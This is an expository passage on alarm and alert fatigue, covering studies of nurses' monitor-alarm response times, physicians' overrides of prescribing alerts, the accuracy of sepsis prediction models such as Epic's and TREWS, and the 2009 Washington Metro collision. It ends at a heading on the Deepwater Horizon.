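For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Half of the sessions were in intensive care and half on a general ward. Up to six cameras in each room captured the monitor, the patient, and the doors and windows through which staff could look in.

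Reviewers classed an alarm as valid if it correctly identified the patient's physical state, and as actionable if it was valid and also led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside. Non-actionable alarms therefore include false alarms and nuisance alarms. The table covers the 2,445 alarms about patients' condition and excludes alarms about equipment problems.

| | Valid, intensive care | Actionable, intensive care | Valid, ward | Actionable, ward |
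|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen level | 83% | 39% | 24% | 2% |
| Heart rate | 95% | 1% | 87% | 0% |
| Breathing rate | 81% | 14% | 48% | 1% |
| All alarms | 76% | 13% | 39% | 1% |

Most of the useless alarms in intensive care were nuisance alarms, while most of those on the ward were false. The choice of remedy depends on the type of alarm. A better sensor might eliminate many of the ward's oxygen alarms but would do little about heart-rate alarms, which were usually correct but almost never needed a response.

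Bonafide and colleagues measured response time only for potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They selected these alarms by type, regardless of the patient's actual condition. They timed each response from the start of the alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in through a door or window. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. For most alarms, a nurse's phone also showed a text with the room number and the word "monitor", but not what was wrong.

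The researchers then grouped the alarms by how many non-actionable ones the same patient's equipment had given in the preceding two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the preceding two hours | Alarms timed | Median response | Time by which nurses had answered 90% | Modelled response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 5.3 min |
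| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min | 7.7 min |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min | 11.5 min |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 63.8 min | 15.6 min |

The modelled times come from fitting a statistical curve to the responses in each group. In intensive care, nurses' modelled response time was about three times as long in the highest group as in the lowest, and on the ward it was about twice as long. In the observed times, however, the median response on the ward was fastest in the highest group, and the slowdown appears only among the slowest responses. The difference between the middle and highest groups wasn't statistically significant in either unit. Only the top 5% of patients had alarm rates as high as 80 in two hours, so the 85 alarms in those two rows may come from very few children.

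Bonafide and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A nurse who is busy with another patient will respond late regardless of earlier alarms. Being busy could also produce the high alarm counts, so slow responses could be a cause of the alarms as well as an effect. If a sensor slips and the nurse can't get there for an hour, useless alarms pile up, and the next response will probably be slow because the nurse is still busy.

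Being filmed could have changed how the nurses behaved, and 4 of the 36 said they had responded faster because of it. Filming probably made responses quicker than usual overall, but it's hard to see how it would create a link between response speed and earlier alarms.

### A larger study with a different result

Between July 2014 and November 2015, Bonafide and another team filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for a total of 551 hours on one medical unit of the same hospital. This time they had enough data to adjust for many factors at once. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms, fewer than 1 in 200, were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect it.

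Other factors made a large difference.

| | Faster responses | Slower responses |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal arrhythmia, 1.2 min | Any other, 10.4 min |
| Nurse's assignment | One patient, 3.5 min | More than one, 10.6 min |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year, 4.4 min | A year or more, 8.8 min |
| Patient's earlier alarms | Some needed action, 5.5 min | None needed action, 10.7 min |
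| Patient's service | Complex care, 5.3 min | Other, 11.1 min |
| Family in the room | No, 6.3 min | Yes, 11.7 min |

These results are evidence against short-term habituation, which should slow a nurse's responses after two hours of frequent alarms. They fit better with the idea that nurses judge how likely each alarm is to matter. Nurses responded about twice as fast when the patient had already had an alarm that needed action, and such an alarm is good evidence that the patient is unstable. Leaving an alarm for a few minutes is less dangerous when a parent is at the bedside and can call for help. Bonafide and colleagues also proposed that nurses use rules of thumb to estimate the chance that an alarm signals a life-threatening problem.

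Workload probably matters too. Nurses with one patient responded three times as fast as nurses with more than one, but hospitals tend to give one-to-one care to the sickest patients, whose alarms are more likely to be important. Responses also slowed slightly with each hour of a shift, which could be due to fatigue or unfinished work.

The effect of experience is harder to interpret. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) calls some of the slowing "chronic alarm fatigue". Years of useless alarms may have made experienced nurses less responsive in a way that a two-hour count can't detect. But they may also be better at telling which alarms can wait, while first-year nurses may rush to every alarm.

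Nurses responded much faster to actionable alarms. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, puts the average response to these alarms at under one minute. Some of that speed may come from how reviewers identify actionable alarms, because an alarm that a nurse answers at once is more likely to lead to treatment than one that has stopped by the time anyone arrives. Reviewers in the 2015 study tried to prevent this problem by also counting alarms that should have led to treatment, although they had to judge this from a recording.

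Researchers disagree about whether the long delays are acceptable. Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses had been good at predicting which alarms would matter, and HealthDay reports that slow responses endangered none of the 100 children. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* quotes a commentary by Azizeh Sowan and Charles Reed, two nursing researchers in San Antonio, who called the response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital. The absence of harm is weak evidence of safety because there were only 50 actionable alarms. If slow responses caused harm after 5% of such alarms, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing no harm in a sample of 50.

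### Evidence from other hospitals

*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) covers 24 observational studies, only two of which examined how a patient's alarm load affected nurses' response times. One was the 2015 study in Philadelphia. In the other, from 2013, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues timed responses to low-oxygen alarms on an adult orthopaedic ward. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to the quarter with the fewest. The number of false alarms made no detectable difference. This pattern fits habituation or overload rather than lost trust, but the 12-second delay is small compared with the delays in Philadelphia.

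Paine and colleagues also list a 2003 study of a cardiac care unit by Billinghurst and colleagues, in which nurses responded more slowly when a smaller share of their alarms was valid. This could reflect lost trust in the alarms, but the nurses who responded more slowly also had sicker patients, so they may have had more to do.

For *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) logged 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. In the two busier departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. At the rates the researchers estimated, an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than 1 second to the high-severity time and about 21 seconds to the low-severity time. Busy staff therefore seem to have kept up with urgent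 alarms by letting the others wait longer. These times aren't comparable with those in Philadelphia, because confirming an alarm on a monitor doesn't necessarily mean checking the patient.

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* says that a link between alarm load and fatigue is generally accepted, but that evidence of its size is lacking and researchers don't agree on how to measure alarm fatigue. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) points to another difficulty in measuring it. An intensive care nurse often has alarms from several patients at once and has to choose between them, so a slow response to one patient may mean that the nurse was responding quickly to another.

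### Deaths linked to alarms

In April 2013, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert about alarm safety. According to ECRI, a non-profit that studies medical safety, the Commission had received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) also cites more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years in a US Food and Drug Administration database.

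These numbers can't give a reliable rate. *Joint Commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety*, in Becker's ASC Review, gives the FDA's total as 566 deaths from January 2005 through June 2010. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, dates the same 566 deaths to 2005 through 2008. The average is about 103 or 142 deaths a year, depending on which is right. The Joint Commission acknowledges in its alert that hospitals underreport such events, and some deaths may be in both databases.

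An alarm-related death may have nothing to do with false alarms. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 50* mentions devices that make similar sounds and default settings that nobody changed, as well as failures to respond. A failure to respond can itself have several causes. Drew and colleagues recount a 2010 case in which a monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a patient's cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed, but staff would have no memory of the alarms whether they had stopped noticing them or were out of earshot.

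Some of the harm comes from disuse. Drew and colleagues write that clinicians sometimes silence alarms from a central station without checking the patient, or disable them permanently. They add that the FDA and a medical device association have warned of deaths after staff silenced monitors. Unlike the inhibited warnings at Guam, a silenced bedside alarm may leave only one patient unprotected, but any nurse can silence one in a moment, without an evaluation or anyone's approval.

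### Wider limits

Widening the alarm limits on a vital sign usually means fewer false alarms but more misses. A 1997 randomised trial that Paine and colleagues review found this trade-off in a recovery room for surgical patients. Some patients' monitors sounded when blood oxygen fell below the usual 90%, and others' only when it fell below 85%. The lower limit produced 61% fewer alarms but significantly more true episodes of low oxygen. Most likely, nurses who heard an alarm at 90% gave oxygen or woke the patient before the level fell further, so some alarms that seemed unnecessary were useful.

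Four other studies in the review combined wider limits with other changes, so the effects of each change cannot be separated. In 2014, Whalen and colleagues reported that a cardiac unit had significantly fewer alarms and no more adverse events after widening the limits and changing which alarms staff treated as urgent. In a 2010 study of a hospital ward, Taenzer and colleagues began monitoring every patient, using wide limits and delayed alarms. Emergency rescues and transfers to intensive care fell, but the ward had no earlier alarm rate for comparison, and the benefit probably came from monitoring patients who had not been monitored before.

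### Short delays

A monitor can also wait a few seconds before it sounds, so that there is no alarm if the reading returns to normal in that time. The researchers in the 1997 trial calculated from their data that a 15-second delay at the usual 90% limit would have removed about as many alarms as lowering the limit did. The delay would also have slowed the detection of sudden, severe falls in oxygen.

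Longer delays before an alarm sounds could remove most alarms in some units. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have prevented nearly all of these, leaving about 73,500 alarms. But an alarm may be brief because somebody dealt with it. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (2021) found that 67% of lower-priority oxygen alarms ended without anyone silencing them, but noted that the monitor's records couldn't show whether a nurse had repositioned the baby or increased its oxygen.

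An extra 30-second delay hardly matters when nurses take 10 minutes to answer a typical alarm, but it matters much more for actionable alarms, which the nurses in Philadelphia answered in under a minute on average. A hospital could limit any harm by exempting alarms for lethal arrhythmias and very low oxygen levels from the delay.

### Fresh electrodes and better software

Changing the electrodes every day is meant to give the monitor a cleaner signal, which should reduce false alarms without causing more misses. Paine and colleagues consider frequent changes and disposable ECG wires promising but unproven. On a children's ward in 2014, Dandoy and colleagues combined daily electrode changes with wider alarm limits, alarm delays and earlier removal of monitors that patients no longer needed. Alarms fell and the team reported no missed emergencies, but they didn't test the fall statistically,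 and the electrodes may have contributed little to it. New electrodes can't reduce correct alarms that need no action, which were the main problem in the Philadelphia intensive care unit.

Software might reject more false alarms by comparing signals, as Drew and colleagues' annotators did. The annotators could classify all but 15 of the 12,671 alarms, and they needed only the seven ECG leads for 94% of them. The monitoring system therefore already had the information needed to reject most of the false alarms. A machine-learning filter is designed to use this information automatically. It is trained on alarms that experts have labelled true or false, then suppresses new alarms that resemble the false ones.

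A filter of this kind can still silence a true alarm and cause a miss. Drew and colleagues' annotators found 260 true asystole alarms and 531 false ones. Suppose a filter removed 90% of the false alarms and only 2% of the true ones. About 53 false alarms and 255 true ones would remain, which would raise the positive predictive value from 33% to 83%. But the filter would have silenced about 5 true asystole alarms in one month. A hospital would need to know whether another alarm or a person would have caught those five events.

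### Whether fewer alarms bring faster responses

Paine and colleagues judged remedies mainly by how many alarms they removed. Fewer alarms can help patients sleep but won't necessarily make nurses respond faster. If the larger Philadelphia study is right, halving the number of useless alarms in a two-hour period might have little effect on response times, but giving nurses fewer patients or more informative phone messages might shorten them.

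*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) measured nurses' responses before and after intensive care units introduced a manual on handling alarms. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. Silencing an alarm without investigating it counted as ineffective, as did any delay, although waiting may sometimes be right when the nurse already knows why the alarm is sounding.

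## Doctors and warnings from prediction models and prescribing software

A nurse at the bedside can usually see whether a monitor's alarm was true, but hospital software also gives warnings that are harder to check. These appear when a doctor orders a drug that may be unsafe for the patient, or when a model estimates that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors reject most drug warnings, often for good reasons. Researchers have measured the accuracy of sepsis warnings far more often than doctors' responses to them.

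### Overriding prescribing alerts

Prescribing software compares each new order with the patient's record and displays an alert if, for example, the drug interacts with another one or the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review that put override rates between 49% and 96%.

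Many overrides are correct because the doctor knows something that the software can't read from the record. For example, an alert about a drug combination is a nuisance alarm if the patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble.

To judge whether overrides are justified, reviewers set criteria for an appropriate override and then read the records of a sample of patients. The results depend heavily on which alerts they sample. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers examined 382 alerts, about half of them overridden, and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. But the researchers had picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, expecting those alerts to be less relevant, so 7.3% is probably too low for drug alerts in general.

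*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports results much less favourable to doctors. Prescribers overrode 78% of 4,120 alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for people with poor kidney function, and reviewers judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29%) appropriate. In most of those 85 cases, the patient's kidney function had dipped below the drug's limit only temporarily or was fluctuating around it.

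The 40 prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts each overrode about 90% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the rest. This difference is consistent with alert fatigue, but prescribers with many alerts may also have had more patients whose kidney problems they already knew about. Researchers would need to review the records to determine whether alert fatigue explains the higher override rate.

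### Overload and habituation in primary care

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. If clinicians are overloaded, they would be expected to accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complicated work or a larger number of uninformative alerts. If they are habituated (the paper's term is "desensitization"), they would be expected to respond well to a new alert at first and less well over time.

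The data came from 112 primary care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of clinics in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. They accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so acceptance had almost no room to fall, and the reminders are more informative. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders.

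The table compares clinicians below and above the median on each measure. A repeat is a reminder the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year.

| Share of reminders accepted | Clinicians below the median | Clinicians above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Patients' other illnesses | 23.5% | 18.9% |
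| Patients per year | 21.7% | 20.7% |
| Visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% |

After adjusting for other factors, Ancker and colleagues estimated that clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. If the first estimate holds, adding reminders can reduce the number accepted. A clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four and just under 10% at five, so the number accepted per visit would fall from 0.60 to 0.56 and then to 0.49.

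This arithmetic assumes that reminders lower acceptance, but low acceptance could also lead to more reminders. A dismissed reminder can come back at the next visit, unless the patient has had the vaccine by then. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then receive more of them, and more repeats, even if the extra ones had no effect on their behaviour. The study didn't vary the reminders experimentally, so it can't rule this out.

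Clinicians' low acceptance of repeated reminders may reflect a judgement about their value as much as overload. They overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the original reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. A clinician with a sound reason for rejecting a reminder probably still has that reason months later.

The annual number of patients and visits made no detectable difference, which Ancker and colleagues take as evidence against a general effect of workload. But these totals mostly measure how much a clinician works, and a part-time clinician can be just as rushed during each visit. Overload also does not easily explain why clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. The reason may be some unmeasured difference between their patients.

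The test of habituation used six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, the flu vaccination reminder, probably because fewer patients still needed the vaccine later in the season. This is evidence against habituation to a particular reminder, but only weak evidence about habituation to reminders in general, because these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 a year and might have stopped paying much attention before any of the six appeared.

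Ancker and colleagues also cite a contrary result from 2012. Embi and Leonard found that doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation would explain the decline, but so would doctors losing interest in the trial.

Timing may matter too. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. The reminders in the New York clinics usually appeared at the same moment. One interviewee reported no fatigue from poor alerts because "we don't rely on those alerts". A survey that measured only fatigue would miss this kind of disuse.

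### Removing and ranking alerts

The simplest remedy is to remove alerts that are rarely useful. Ancker and colleagues suggest starting with repeated alerts. They cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts.

That fall doesn't necessarily mean that pharmacists paid more attention to the remaining alerts. Suppose they had been accepting 70 of every 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removed 500 that they would have overridden anyway. They would still accept 70, now out of 500, and the override rate would drop to 86% with no change in their behaviour. Removing those alerts would still save pharmacists 500 interruptions. To show that it also improved their responses, researchers would have to track acceptance of the alerts the hospital kept.

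Tiered alert systems rank warnings by severity, so that a dangerous interaction interrupts the doctor and a minor one appears as a less intrusive note. As with the graded alerts in Wickens and Colcombe's simulated cockpit, this can help only if warnings in the top tier are much more likely to need action than the rest. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that single-site studies have found tiering feasible. This is weak evidence that tiering helps, because a hospital can run a tiered system successfully without its doctors prescribing more safely.

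The review treats two other proposals the same way. One would require doctors to justify overriding a severe alert. The other would use machine learning to suppress alerts based on each prescriber's past responses. The second seems risky where prescribers have bad habits. A filter trained on the kidney-drug overrides could learn to hide the alerts that prescribers were wrong to reject.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

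Early treatment improves a patient's chances of surviving sepsis, but the first symptoms are vague. More than half of US hospitals use record software from Epic Systems. In 2018, the company released a model that calculates a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019.

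| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model gave no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis prediction model gave alerts for 18% of hospital stays and missed 67% of sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so doctors who evaluated each patient only at the first alert would have to see about 8 to find one with sepsis. If they responded to repeated alerts, they would need 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

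The counts in the table imply a d′ of about 0.5, well below the 1.33 of the cockpit alert that Wickens and Colcombe gave to student pilots.

Even the true alerts were often of little use. Only 183 of them were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics, about one in every 38 patients the model flagged.

Epic had reported much better results. A common measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, while the researchers found 0.63. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined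 sepsis and its timing differently.

The timing matters because a doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A high score could therefore result from the doctor's suspicion, which would make the alert a nuisance alarm about a patient already under treatment. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

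There is less evidence about how staff responded. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this to alert fatigue, the burden on staff, and the model's errors. Some staff may have read alerts without acknowledging them.

### TREWS

Clinicians responded to far more of the alerts from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes two design choices that should reduce false alarms. The model accounts for other illnesses that can resemble sepsis, and, after feedback from clinicians, its developers changed it to give an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which presumably shortens the warning time somewhat.

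Over two years at five hospitals, the sepsis warning system TREWS issued 31,591 alerts across 469,419 patient encounters and flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians recorded an evaluation of 89% of the alerts, including 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. So clinicians will check most of a system's alerts even when they reject more than half of them.

Factors other than the share of true alerts may also help explain the difference from the Epic model. Clinicians and nurses had helped design TREWS, the hospitals supported its use, and staff could enter their evaluations on a page within the system. The 38% for TREWS and the 12% for the Epic model also aren't directly comparable, because clinicians who had just seen a TREWS alert decided whether it was true, whereas Wong and colleagues applied fixed criteria to the records.

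Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, linked prompt responses to TREWS sepsis alerts with lower mortality. They compared patients with sepsis whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alerts no clinician confirmed in that time. The study did not randomly assign patients to these groups. Doctors may confirm sepsis faster when it is easy to recognise or when the ward has enough staff to treat everyone promptly, and these patients might have done better even without an alert. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences.

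Both groups had alerts, so the comparison is about the benefit of responding quickly. Even a perfectly fair comparison of these groups wouldn't show how patients would have fared in a hospital without TREWS.

### The second Epic model

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each health system so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

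| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median lead over clinicians, true alerts | 7.1 h | 3.4 h | 1.4 h | 3.2 h |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. At the same 60% hit rate, the old version's positive predictive value was only 7% to 14%. The rates in the table imply a d′ of about 1.2 at Michigan and 2.0 at MetroHealth. MetroHealth's false-alarm rate was a third of Oregon's, but a larger share of its alerts were false because sepsis was much rarer there.

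The first three rows count each encounter once. The fourth counts every score above the threshold, so a patient whose score stays high for a day adds dozens. Unless the hospital silences repeat alerts, the number clinicians see may be closer to the fourth row.

The results also exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so flagging 60% of the remaining cases there is equivalent to flagging about 42% of all sepsis cases.

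Clinicians at the four systems saw the alerts, but Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy, not how clinicians responded to individual alerts or the effect on deaths. Two other evaluations from 2026 couldn't measure responses because clinicians never saw the model's scores.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham health system. At one threshold, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 8.7 encounters for each case it caught. The first version had about the same ratio at Michigan but caught only a third of cases, though the two studies defined sepsis differently. The second version's scores may still partly reflect doctors' suspicions. Its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers used only scores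 from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

### Silencing repeated sepsis alerts

A hospital can silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first one. In the four-system validation, a simulated eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were false. Wong and colleagues recommend some form of silencing.

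In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version of a sepsis prediction model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The model gave 6 false alerts for each true one when they counted each stay once, and 24 when they assessed its predictions hour by hour. Silencing alerts for eight hours reduced the hourly AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing. They think early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, were suppressing alerts that would have come closer to its onset.

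The scoring method may explain part of the drop. If a patient had an alert five hours before sepsis began, an hourly analysis could count the silence that followed as a series of misses, even though the doctor already had the warning. But the silence is dangerous when a doctor examines a patient, finds nothing wrong and hears nothing more as the patient gets worse. Ending the silence early if the patient's score rises sharply might prevent this. Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed a similar temporary suppression for air traffic alerts.

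### Whether sepsis alerts help patients

Sepsis alert systems are associated with fewer deaths, despite their false alarms. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies that reported deaths. The risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly. The alerts may not have caused the reduction in deaths, because hospitals that introduce them may train staff or change their treatment of sepsis at the same time.

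Few evaluations of machine-learning alerts measure outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies had done so. One studied TREWS, and another compared patients before and after a hospital introduced an alert.

The third was a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, which randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or ordinary care. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% without it. Because assignment was random, the trial is better evidence than the TREWS comparison that the alert itself changed what doctors did. But these percentages cover only patients who had sepsis, so they don't show whether false alarms led doctors to give other patients antibiotics they didn't need.

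## Control rooms that silenced or ignored their alarms

The alarms in a control room may cover a whole railway, oil rig or refinery, and the people who configure them can decide for everyone which alarms make a sound and which disappear from the screen. Such decisions preceded two fatal accidents, although investigators didn't treat them as the main cause of either.

### How the Washington Metro lost track of a train

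On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. The crash killed nine people, including the driver of the moving train.

Metro divides its track into about 3,000 sections, each with its own track circuit. A transmitter sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end of the section. When a train enters, its wheels divert the signal away from the receiver, and the control system registers the section as occupied. This design is meant to fail safely. If a transmitter breaks, the signal also disappears, and the system keeps trains out of the section even if it is empty.

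The circuit at Fort Totten failed in the opposite way, indicating an empty section even when a train was there. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), this happened because the transmitter produced a stray signal that resembled the real one and reached the receiver through the equipment racks instead of the rails.

The problem became severe on 17 June, when a crew replaced the part that connects the transmitter to the rails. To make the circuit work with the new part, they raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, which was within its normal range. At that setting, the stray signal was strong enough to keep the circuit from detecting trains.

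Over the next five days the circuit missed almost every train, but no trains collided. The control system sends speed commands only to trains that it detects, so a train entering this section stopped receiving them and began to slow down. It usually coasted into the next section, where the system detected it again. But the driver of train 214 was operating manually in heavy traffic and entered at about 25 mph, below the 45 mph he was allowed. His train stopped with its whole length inside the faulty section. The system then commanded the train behind, which was running automatically, to accelerate to 55 mph. Its driver used the emergency brake, but too late to prevent a collision.

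Metro's operator, WMATA, had seen a similar failure in 2005 near Rosslyn station, where two drivers braked just in time to avoid hitting undetected trains. Its engineers found that a faulty circuit could pass a test near either end and still miss a train in the middle. They told technicians to test the middle too, but none of the six maintenance staff interviewed after the Fort Totten crash knew of the instruction. Technicians who checked the Fort Totten circuit after the new part went in tested it at only one end, and the circuit passed.

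### Eight thousand alarms a week

Metro's control centre received about 5,000 alarms a week for circuits that indicated a train where there was none, and about 3,000 for circuits that seemed to have lost a train, an average of one alarm every 76 seconds. About 100 circuits produced most of the alarms.

Many of these alarms were correct, since the circuits were malfunctioning, but they were nuisance alarms in that WMATA required no specific response to them. Circuits that flickered between "occupied" and "vacant" set off alarms for both phantom trains and hidden trains in quick succession. WMATA classed both kinds of alarm as minor because there were so many, even though a hidden train can cause a collision and a phantom train causes a delay.

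If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it. The Fort Totten circuit's alarms disappeared this way for five days. A symbol on the track display marked the circuit as faulty, but it changed back whenever the circuit appeared to recover.

Under another rule, the software deleted a train from the display without an alarm if every sign of it vanished for 30 seconds. This removed more than 1,000 phantom trains a week, but it could also remove a real train that had stopped inside a faulty section.

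The NTSB wrote that so many alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" controllers to circuit malfunctions. This is an inference from the number of alarms, not a measurement of how controllers responded. Tyson (2010) reported in the Washington Post that control centre workers were not acknowledging the alarms, but this is weak evidence of desensitisation because the software acknowledged minor alarms for them.

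The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to know a collision was coming or to warn either driver. Their display wasn't designed to warn of collisions, so even a perfectly attentive controller might not have helped in the last minute. The alarms could have been more useful in the five days before the crash, when there was still time to take the circuit out of service.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the circuit failure and WMATA's failure to adopt the 2005 test throughout the system. It listed the lack of a safety culture and poor monitoring of the train control system as contributing factors, but not the number of alarms. It also found that managers gave malfunctions a low priority, which probably influenced how technicians, controllers and drivers responded. The control centre had opened a work order for the flickering circuit on 17 June, but nobody acted on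 it. Repairs that affected train movements came first.

Habituation therefore explains only part of the failure. The organisation treated these alarms as unimportant, and it isn't clear how even a fully alert controller was supposed to respond to one.

After the Rosslyn incidents, WMATA's engineers wrote a better detector, software that looked for physically impossible movements. A four-car train can't completely leave one section within 3 seconds of entering the next, so a circuit that shows such a departure has probably stopped detecting the train. WMATA had stopped using the software before the accident.

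Tests after the crash suggest the tool could have helped. WMATA first tested 96 circuits that the tool had flagged or that shared a control room with flagged ones, and 20 (21%) had a stray signal reaching the receiver. When technicians later tested 1,482 circuits across the system, 82 (about 6%) had this problem. The comparison is rough because WMATA was still refining the tool and the test during the first round. Only 8 of the 82 had a stray signal strong enough to require correction under WMATA's criteria.

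### The general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon

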